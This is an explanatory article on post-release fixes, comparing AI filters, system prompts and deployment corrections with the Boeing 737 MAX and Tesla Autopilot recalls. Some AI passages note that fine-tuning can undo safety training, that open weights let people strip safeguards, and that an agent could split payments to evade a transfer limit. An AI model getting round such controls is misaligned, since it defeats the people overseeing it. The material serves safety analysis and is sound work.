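# Fixing AI Systems After Release: Warnings, Filters and Other Add-On Measures, and When They Are Not Enough

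## What a fix after release is, and how safety engineering ranks fixes

A fix after release is a change a company makes to a product, or to the conditions of its use, after people have started using it and someone has found that it can cause harm. Makers of cars and aircraft have issued such fixes for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too, often within days of a complaint. For example, they put a disclaimer under a chatbot's answers, stop an image generator from accepting certain words, or cut off a coding assistant's access to a tool.

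Most of these fixes are add-on measures, usually warnings, filters or usage limits, which are added to a product without changing its underlying design. Some are stop-gaps, which the developer intends to keep only until a permanent fix is ready. A redesign changes the product itself to remove or greatly reduce the source of the harm. A developer can also return users to an earlier version (a rollback), or take the product or one of its features out of use, for everyone or for some group (a withdrawal).

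The long-standing default in safety engineering is to try redesign before add-on measures. This order only partly fits AI products.

### The vocabulary of risk

The standard definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards, wrote it for the committees that draft safety rules for particular products.

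Harm, in their definition, is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a lawnmower's blade is a hazard even while the mower sits in the shed. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. A fix can work on any of these. If a chatbot sometimes states a wrong drug dose, blocking dosage questions reduces exposure, better training makes the wrong answer rarer, and a line advising the user to ask a pharmacist gives someone a chance to catch the error.

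Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. It is never zero, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They advise against the word "safe" and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers are likely to take "safety" as a guarantee. What counts as tolerable also depends on what is achievable and at what cost, and it needs review when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. A fix can therefore become inadequate even though the product hasn't changed. A small number of accidents doesn't show that a fix is adequate either, because it does not necessarily imply a low risk.

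Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities. For example, people will ask medical questions even if the terms of use forbid them, so under this definition the developer has to plan for those questions.

### Design first, then guards, then information

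When a risk is too high, ISO/IEC prescribe an order of priority for reducing it:

1. inherently safe design, meaning changes to the design or operating characteristics of the product that eliminate hazards or reduce risks;
2. guards and protective devices;
3. information for end users, such as instructions and warnings.

They rank the measures this way because protection inherent in the product's design is likely to keep working, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed guards break down or people get round them, and users may not follow the information. Guards are for cases where safe design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. Information may not substitute for the correct application of design measures or guards, so a manufacturer who could have fitted a guard does not meet the standard by printing a label instead.

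Marc Green, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people behave around machines), gives a second rationale in *Safety Hierarchy*, which sorts measures by how much they depend on the user. Design changes do not depend on the user at all, and neither do tamper-proof guards that completely separate people from the hazard. Guards that someone can remove or forget depend on the user somewhat, and warnings, training and procedures depend on the user almost entirely. The more a measure depends on the user, the less reliable it is, because people get tired, work under pressure, and have seen many warnings that no accident followed. Green adds that warnings work worst where the user perceives no risk, which is where they would be most useful. Businesses still like warnings because they are cheap and move responsibility for an accident onto the person who ignored them.

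Green acknowledges that the order has limits. It is a rule of thumb, not a scientific principle. Published versions differ in the number of steps and in how they arrange the lower ones, and training can sometimes work better than a warning. Engineers can also combine measures. They can use the order to decide where to look first, but it doesn't imply that every redesign is better than every guard.

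### The layers of an AI product

ISO/IEC wrote the guide years before chatbots, so anyone applying it to a chatbot has to decide what counts as design. It helps to separate the model from the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A developer can intervene at any of the following layers.

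| Layer | What it is | Nearest level in the order of priority |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images and other examples from which the model learns | Safe design |
| Weights after pre-training | The numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network; the first, largest round of training produces them | Safe design |
| Post-training | Further training on chosen examples, or with rewards and penalties for outputs | Safe design in form, often weaker in effect |
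| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's text | No clean match |
| Filter | A separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it | Guard |
| Feature and usage limits | Caps on messages, or no access to the web or other tools | Guard; closer to design if the feature goes for good |
| Warnings and terms of use | Text for the user to read | Information |

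Post-training changes the weights, so it looks like redesign, but it may leave the hazard in place. A model that learned chemistry from its data and was later trained to refuse certain chemistry questions still contains that knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. They also report that "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge, hide it more than they remove it. They consider keeping hazardous material out of the training data the closest option to inherently safe design, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

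The system prompt sits outside the weights, like a guard, but it cannot block anything. It works only if the model follows it, so it resembles the third level, information for use, with the model as the reader. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) contrasts training rules into the weights, which makes behaviour consistent but is inflexible while the system is running, with prompting, which is flexible but which models follow unevenly. This contrast explains why developers turn to the system prompt when they need a fix quickly, and why they should not expect much certainty from it.

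The residual risk from filters is easier to measure. A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop, and a false positive is a harmless case it blocks. Suppose a service receives 200,000 harmful requests and 100 million harmless ones in a month. A filter with a miss rate of 1 per cent lets 2,000 harmful requests through, and if it blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it blocks 100,000 of them. A stricter filter lets fewer harmful requests through but usually blocks more harmless ones.

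*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a theoretical limit on filters for language models that can produce any finite string of text. A computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem gives no error rates, and a filter that falls under it might still be very good in practice. Developers can also combine measures, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends several layers of defence so that safety never depends on just one. However, multiplying the layers' failure rates together underestimates the risk when a single cause can defeat several layers at once (a common-mode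 failure).

### Why developers patch first

Although safe design should come first, AI developers regularly start with add-on measures, partly because of cost. No company will redevelop a system from scratch to fix one bad answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

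This argument is weaker than it first appears, because a developer can also adjust an existing model with a further round of post-training, which needs far less computing power. Even that takes time, because the developer has to collect examples, train on them, and check that the fault is gone and that the repair has not caused a new one elsewhere.

The other obstacle, which would remain even if computing were free, is that a trained model has no faulty part to replace. A mechanic can find a car's leaking brake hose and fit a new one. But a neural network learns its behaviour from data, not from code an engineer wrote for the purpose, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly. An engineer who wants to stop one kind of answer generally can't identify the weights responsible and edit them without changing anything else.

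A filter avoids both problems. Because it is a separate program, the team can add it without changing the model, test it on the examples in the complaint, and remove it if it causes problems. A narrow filter, such as a list of blocked words, can ship in hours. For an urgent harm, that speed makes users safer, and leaving the fault in place for three months while preparing an ideal redesign would be worse for them. But when the complaints stop, the team is no longer under the same pressure to do the slower work.

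### A toolbox for models already in use

Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out what a developer can do in such a case. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and had catastrophic risks mainly in mind, but their list covers most of what companies do about lesser harms too. It has five kinds of correction:

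1. Restrictions on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps access open only to an approved list.
2. Limits on frequency. These cap the prompts that a user can send per hour, the calls that the model can make to other software, or the number of applications built on it.
3. Restrictions on capabilities or features. The group is broad: filters on outputs, a shorter context window (the amount of text that the model can take into account at once), session resets, limits on autonomous action, and attempts to train a dangerous capability away.
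4. Restrictions on use. A developer can ban high-stakes applications, offer a narrower model for a single task, or cut off tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown. This runs from pulling the model off the market to destroying it, and can include a ban on its return until independent reviewers approve.

Nearly all of these measures count as guarding in the order of priority. The narrower model and the removal of a capability come closest to redesign, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that training on human feedback, a common method for removing a capability, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. The list doesn't include warnings to users, which makes sense for the threats they considered, because a warning will not stop a person who wants to design a pathogen.

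They also divide the response into four stages. In preparation, the developer works out which threats are plausible, sets the thresholds that will trigger a correction, decides who can order one, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model. During monitoring, the developer gathers test results, user reports and news of incidents, and separates real alarms from false ones. The third stage, execution, consists of containment and remediation, which are easy to confuse. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, disabling that account contains the incident (unless the design is already circulating), while remediation means changing the model or its safeguards so that the next person who tries will fail. In recovery, the developer decides whether to restore service, notifies customers, and reviews the root cause.

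One of their invented scenarios shows a stop-gap working as it should. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users find that they can now run autonomous agents on the model. Some of those agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding further restrictions and tracking before it lifts the restored limit.

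Companies have reasons to stop after containment, or not to act at all. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, damaged reputation, legal risk where contracts do not allow for an interruption, and the fear that a less careful competitor will take their customers. These pressures grow as other businesses build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because of fabricated content. Neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of other products would be much more expensive.

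### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of these corrections assume that the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues say the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter, count or refuse requests, or substitute another model. Open weights are files that anyone can download and run. A copy on someone else's computer sends nothing back to the developer, and deleting the original does not affect it. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and someone who wants the fault will keep the old file. The developer loses control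 in the same way if a closed model's weights are stolen.

When a developer releases a model's weights, they include any safeguards trained into them, but people who download the weights also have everything they need to remove those safeguards. One skilled team can do this and post the modified model for ordinary users to download. A company that hosts an open model for its customers can still add a filter to its own copy, but it can't control what others do with theirs.

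This moves the work to before release. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained from the start on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. By contrast, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Filtering is still an incomplete defence, because a model that never learned a dangerous fact can use it if someone supplies the relevant document, and researchers do not yet know well which training content produces which capability. Releasing a model in steps also helps, because the developer keeps the option of withdrawing it for longer. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely through its own interface, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

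### When an outside control outranks a change to the model

Catalogues of possible measures have grown quickly since 2023. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents. Many of the measures are listed without the risk they are meant to address, and developers still have to decide which to try first.

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York have proposed a ranking of fixes for AI in a white paper on "guardrails", a loose term for controls on what a model does. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), the notice announcing it, considers whether the guardrail idea is too simple and what safety engineering could add. The ranking places some engineered controls outside the model above changes to the model itself, which reverses the usual order of design before guards.

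There is a good argument for relying on simple external controls in AI systems. The preference for design assumes that a property built into a product stays there. This holds for a machine with no sharp edges, but much less well for a neural network after another round of training. Training makes an unwanted output rarer without guaranteeing its absence, and nobody can verify its absence by inspecting the weights. Test results before release don't reliably predict behaviour in use either. However, engineers can specify, analyse and test a simple device or a short piece of conventional software to a high standard. If an AI agent prepares payments and the bank's own software rejects any single transfer above £500, no such transfer goes through, whatever the model produces. Green's version of the hierarchy already has room for this, since it puts tamper-proof guards that fully separate people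 from the hazard in the same top group as design.

In the payment example, the reversal is reasonable only if three conditions hold. A program must be able to check the rule exactly, which is the condition in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Every route to the harm must pass through the control; an agent that could split one payment into ten would defeat a limit on single transfers. And the engineers must know where the system will operate. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a definite context of use, such as a self-driving car on roads of a known layout, from "upstream" safety, which concerns what a general model might do anywhere, such as explain how to make a bomb. Dependable outside controls are mostly suited to downstream safety. A filter that has to judge whether a paragraph of chemistry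 is dangerous is usually a trained model too, and as hard to verify as the one it checks, so the argument for ranking a spending limit above retraining does not apply to it.

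## Boeing 737 MAX: instructions to pilots in place of a grounding

The Boeing 737 MAX is a passenger jet that entered airline service in May 2017. One crashed in October 2018 after its flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let the other aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a redesign, and relied on instructions to pilots in the meantime. Information for users comes last in the order of priority for safety measures, but the conditions for using it as a stop-gap were about as favorable as they can be, because pilots are professionals who train for emergencies and airlines were legally required to put the instructions in the flight manual. A second aircraft still crashed less than five months after the first.

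### How one sensor could push the nose down

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which made its nose more prone to rise at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wings stall, or lose lift. To counter this, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted without input from the pilots, but only when they were flying by hand with the flaps up.

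In November 2018 Boeing engineers described the fault in slides for the company's own safety review board, which the House Transportation Committee of the US Congress later published. A single bad reading could lead to a dive as follows:

1. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer is active on any flight, and MCAS used only that computer's sensor.
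2. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took a little over nine seconds.
3. Pulling back on the control column did not stop the movement, because Boeing had made MCAS bypass the cutout that would have stopped it.
4. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a thumb switch for electric trim, but using the switch also reset MCAS. Five seconds after the pilot let go, if the reading was still high, MCAS started again.
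5. Each movement began from wherever the stabiliser already stood. If the pilot had not fully reversed the previous one, the tilt built up until the elevator, the surface that the column controls, could no longer hold the nose up.

Two cutout switches between the pilots' seats turned off the stabiliser's electric motor. The pilots then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor. According to the FAA's preliminary review of the aircraft (2020), an earlier repair had left this sensor miscalibrated and nobody had noticed. It and the aircraft's other sensor disagreed by about 20 degrees. The House Transportation Committee's staff memo *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) records that another crew had similar problems in the same aircraft the day before, but flew on with manual trim and landed safely. The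 airline serviced the aircraft and cleared it to fly. On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots

On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that pointed crews to an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command from the pilots. The FAA made the procedure compulsory the next day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual. The instructions applied if the stabiliser moved on its own and the crew saw any of nine signs, such as a shaking control column on one side, disagreeing airspeed readings, or an autopilot that would not engage. The crew then had to disconnect the autopilot, control the nose with the column and electric trim,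 set the cutout switches to CUTOUT, and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

This measure was very cheap. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version published in the Federal Register, the FAA estimated that it would take one hour of work per aircraft and cost $85 each, or $3,825 for all 45 aircraft on the US register. The FAA called the directive an interim action but set no expiry date. It wrote that it might consider further rules if a final action was "later identified".

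Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the directive mentioned MCAS by name. Most crews had never heard of it, because Boeing had asked in 2016 to remove it from the pilots' manual and the FAA had agreed. FAA engineers mentioned it in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later said that an unfamiliar name could have confused crews in an emergency, and that recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more than troubleshooting MCAS.

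This argument has some merit, since the cutout switches stop the motor whatever set it off. But the argument assumes that the crew will recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway, and that the list in the directive was too long and unspecific to help a crew tell what was wrong. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring any training.

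Other omissions were less visible. Boeing's bulletin included a warning that the movement could restart five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch, but the text that the FAA ordered into the manual omitted it. One of the nine signs was a message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. This message worked on fewer than a fifth of the aircraft because of a software error that Boeing had known about since August 2017. Boeing also did not prepare crews for the likelihood that many of these alarms would come at once.

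On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent another message that described MCAS by name. Later that month, Boeing officials told the pilots' union at American Airlines that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". One of them also said that the trained pilot was part of the system, and on that basis Boeing could deny that MCAS had a single point of failure.

### The FAA's risk estimate

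On 3 December 2018 the FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how dangerous the fault was. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe TARAM as a process for quantifying the risk from safety problems in aircraft already in service. The FAA uses the numbers to decide whether a condition is unsafe.

With the directive in force but MCAS unchanged, the analysts projected about 15 more fatal crashes and some 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet that would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. The House committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years and other accounts at up to 45, which means an average of one crash every two or three years. The analysts assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

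The expected number of crashes is the number of times the fault occurs over the life of the fleet, multiplied by the share of crews that fail to respond in time. If that share is 1 in 100, as assumed, 15 crashes correspond to about 1,500 faults. If 10 in 100 crews fail to respond in time, the same 1,500 faults would cause 150 crashes, or between three and five a year.

The lifetime total is a poor guide to the risk before the fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Only 387 aircraft were in service in March 2019, about 8 per cent of the eventual fleet. For that number of aircraft, the FAA's rate implies a chance of roughly 2 in 100 of a fatal crash in the seven months from December to July. The FAA's own figure seems to have been lower. The form that the House Transportation Committee published apparently gives an expected toll of 2.01 deaths before the fix, against a guidance value of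 3. At about 195 deaths per crash, that is a chance of about 1 in 100. FAA staff concluded on the form that the risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software.

If this second figure was calculated from the share of failing crews in the same way, it also changes in proportion to that share. Only the first row of the table comes from the FAA. The other rows change that share and no other input.

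| Crews that respond in time | Fatal crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected deaths before the fix (guidance value: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 15 | 2 |
| 98 in 100 | 30 | 4 |
| 95 in 100 | 75 | 10 |
| 90 in 100 | 150 | 20 |

The result exceeds the guidance value once about 1.5 crews in 100 fail. Justifying continued flights therefore required knowing the crew failure rate to within half a percentage point, but the FAA had assumed that rate without measuring it.

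Some evidence already cast doubt on whether crews would cope. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one of Boeing's own test pilots met an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012. The pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, while FAA guidance assumed four, and called the result "catastrophic". The investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, so the agency's analysts probably could not take it into account. But the analysts did know that two Lion Air crews had met the fault in the same aircraft on successive days, and that one of them had crashed. If 99 of 100 crews cope, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is only about 2 per cent. However, those crews flew before the directive, and the FAA was counting on the new instructions to improve the odds.

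A fairly small simulator trial could have checked the FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. If the true rate were ten times higher, a test with 30 ordinary airline crews would have had about a 96 per cent chance of showing at least one failure. Confirming a rate as low as one in 100 would have taken several hundred crews.

### The argument over keeping the aircraft in service

The analysis became public in December 2019, at a hearing of the House committee. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety and that he did not know why the agency had not grounded the aircraft. According to Aerospace America (2019), Dickson replied that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" and that the agency had thought the directive was enough. He also said the root cause of the Lion Air crash had not been known. The committee considered this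 misleading because Dickson later wrote that the FAA had already decided to require a change to MCAS when it issued the directive.

According to FlightGlobal (2019), Dickson said the December analysis was meant to determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing added that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that an FAA review board had judged the directive and bulletin sufficient until the software was ready. *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (Roll Call, 2019) quotes a written statement in which the FAA said it had used the analysis to validate the directive.

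The FAA's interpretation of the 15-crash estimate is more convincing. The estimate assumed decades of flying with the fault uncorrected, which nobody was proposing, and grounding every aircraft with a comparable long-term risk would ignore how soon a repair was due. The committee's criticism is stronger for the months before the fix. The low estimate of risk in that period depended almost entirely on the 99-in-100 figure, which the committee's staff, all from the Democratic majority, called a gross overestimate. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, so more crews were exposed to the fault every month. In February 2019, FAA officials were still telling DeFazio that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

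Congress later ordered the National Academies to review TARAM, and their experts made 13 recommendations for improving it. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the experts.

### The second crash

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people on board. False data from one sensor had set off MCAS, as on Lion Air 610.

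This time the crew had the instructions and, at first, followed them. According to the 2019 staff memo, which draws on the preliminary Ethiopian investigation, the pilots used the cutout switches as the checklist required. But they had not reduced engine power after take-off, and the aircraft had reached 450 to 500 knots. At that speed, the force of the air on the tail can make the hand wheel very hard or nearly impossible to turn. The stabiliser was already tilted, and the crew could not move it back. They turned the electric system on again, against the instruction to leave it off, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

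The FAA's directive said that crews could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching the motor off, and that they could trim by hand afterwards. It did not warn that speed might prevent hand trimming. The procedure therefore worked only if the crew carried out the steps in the right order and early enough, which the text did not make clear. The risk analysis treated a crew as either responding in time or not. The Ethiopian crew identified the right procedure and threw the right switches but still lost the aircraft.

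The pilots also had to deal with many alarms. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the startle of a sudden crisis is real and "huge" and interferes with quick analysis. According to a 2016 dissertation at the University of North Dakota, pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after being startled. MCAS could complete several movements in that time.

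### Three days to a grounding

On 11 March the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data to act on. By the next day authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and elsewhere had grounded the aircraft. That evening the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On the morning of 13 March Boeing showed FAA officials satellite data in which the two flights followed similar paths. It also showed them a part from the wreckage which proved that the flaps had been up, which meant that MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

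The other regulators had much the same facts but grounded the aircraft, because they wanted evidence that it was safe before it flew again, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of danger before grounding it. Either policy can be defended in general, but the FAA's is hard to justify for an aircraft flying with a known fault under an interim measure. The directive was supposed to prevent a second crash shortly after take-off, and the agency could have decided in November that such a crash would ground the fleet until investigators had ruled out MCAS.

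O'Brien and colleagues, writing about AI, place decisions of this kind in the preparation stage, before anyone is under pressure. Nothing went wrong on a MAX during the three days of hesitation, so the lack of a trigger did more damage earlier. In November Boeing had spoken of a fix in about six weeks, whereas the FAA estimated July, and the instructions to pilots stayed in force by default. A rule that tied continued flying to a deadline, a limit on new deliveries, or a successful simulator trial would have forced the FAA to reconsider its assumption while there was still time.

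### What the redesign changed

The grounding lasted 20 months, the longest for a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*). In November 2020 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 instructions and required new software for the flight control computers.

The new software removes the steps that had turned one bad reading into a dive. MCAS now uses both sensors and has safeguards to keep a single false reading from activating it. It can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it must stop while the pilots can still control the nose with the elevator. Boeing also made the two flight control computers monitor each other and shut down erroneous stabiliser commands.

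The fixes still included information for pilots but no longer relied mainly on it. Boeing repaired the sensor-disagreement message on all aircraft, rewrote eight emergency procedures and proposed new training. Airlines also had to test the sensors on every aircraft and, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, make a check flight before it returned to service.

By August 2020 the FAA had spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing work that Boeing had once said would take a few weeks. It took longer partly because Boeing began with a narrow repair to the conditions that activate and reset MCAS, and the FAA then widened the review to the system around it. The wider review revealed another possible failure of the flight control computers, separate from the sensor fault. This failure was extremely unlikely, but a crew could have survived it only by reacting in time. The mutual monitoring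 now covers it. The FAA requires that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, a safe landing must not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure.

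## Tesla Autopilot: a software recall and the regulator's review of it

Tesla's Autopilot depends on a person reacting in time, unlike the redesigned stabiliser system of the 737 MAX. It combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever the car can't handle a situation.

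In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly all its cars on US roads because Autopilot's safeguards against inattentive drivers might be too weak. The remedy was a software update that the cars downloaded wirelessly. Four months later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a formal review of whether the remedy worked.

### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

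NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out what it found. The investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on, and 467 of them fell into three types:

- In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
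- In 145 the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and usually left its lane almost at once.
- In 111 the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by turning the wheel, without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept going with nobody steering.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, the driver would have seen it for at least five seconds, which at 70 mph is about 150 metres of road. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with records of what the driver did, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

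These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that let drivers do so much, and that Tesla was an outlier in the industry. In the other makers' cars it tested, lane-keeping paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which can discourage drivers from steering. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

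Tesla held that the driver operates the car and is responsible for it at all times. That may settle who is to blame after a crash, but a safety regulator also has to consider what drivers will predictably do. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In Guide 51's terms, the manufacturer has to plan for such misuse.

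### What the update changed

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, but on 5 December 2023 it decided to issue a recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. A week later it filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | What the update added | Limits |
|---|---|---|
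| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer is off | A setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two; turning the wheel then cancels cruise control as well, and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls | Drivers can still switch it on there |
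| Drivers stop attending as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the settings |
| Drivers stop attending during the journey | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Applies only after repeated detected lapses |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

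Most of these measures are warnings, or safeguards that depend on detecting inattention. The suspension is the strictest, but a driver who can satisfy the checks while looking elsewhere will never trigger it. The drivers in NHTSA's crash files had satisfied the earlier checks.

The recall changed only software. Cars built without a cabin camera still lack one, so the system has less information for judging whether their drivers are watching the road. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except in cars that also have a separate city-streets feature, but the update did not restrict it to those highways. Such a restriction would have been closer to a redesign, because it would have removed the hazard on other roads whether or not the driver was attentive. The recall also did not change the name Autopilot or the resistance in the steering wheel.

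Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, tried the update and said in February 2024 that it "addresses minor inconveniences rather than fixing the real problems", according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management.

### The recall query

A recall query is an investigation into whether a manufacturer's remedy has dealt with the defect. NHTSA opened this one, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, when it closed the original investigation. The agency had three main grounds for opening the query.

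NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six happened when the car lost grip, and five happened after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer, so all three of the earlier crash types had recurred. The document that opened the review lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

NHTSA had also tested updated cars at its research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This suggests that a driver can avoid much of the update's benefit by covering the camera, and it raises doubts about how well the update works in cars without one. The test was preliminary, however, and the letter gives no result for an uncovered camera, so it doesn't prove that the update had no effect.

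The remaining ground for the review was the single-pull setting, which Tesla offered to address accidental cancellation. Owners of cars already on the road had to find it in a menu and switch it on. They could switch it off just as easily, and the test engineers found that this was possible even while driving. Krisher (2024) reported in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* that Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the agency was asking how Tesla could claim to have a remedy that was not switched on.

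### How NHTSA tried to measure the effect

The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall show that the update did not end the problem, but not whether it helped. They amount to fewer than five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the year or so to the end of August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. The apparent large drop is uncertain because the later count was preliminary and left out cars that had not yet installed the update, and neither count is adjusted for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

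NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for mileage. It wanted monthly totals with and without Autopilot in use for the period before the recall, and weekly totals for the period afterwards, with the Autopilot miles split between cars that had the update and cars that did not. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate, and comparing the two groups in the same week means bad weather affects both.

Even this comparison would probably be weak, because the update spread so fast. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 90 per cent of the recalled cars had it by the end of March 2024. Suppose those cars did nine-tenths of the Autopilot driving and had 20 crashes. If the update had no effect, the remaining cars should have had about two, and it is hard to learn much from so few. Tesla also doesn't hear of every crash, because it mostly receives crash data when an airbag or a similar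 device fires, and NHTSA found that an airbag fires in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

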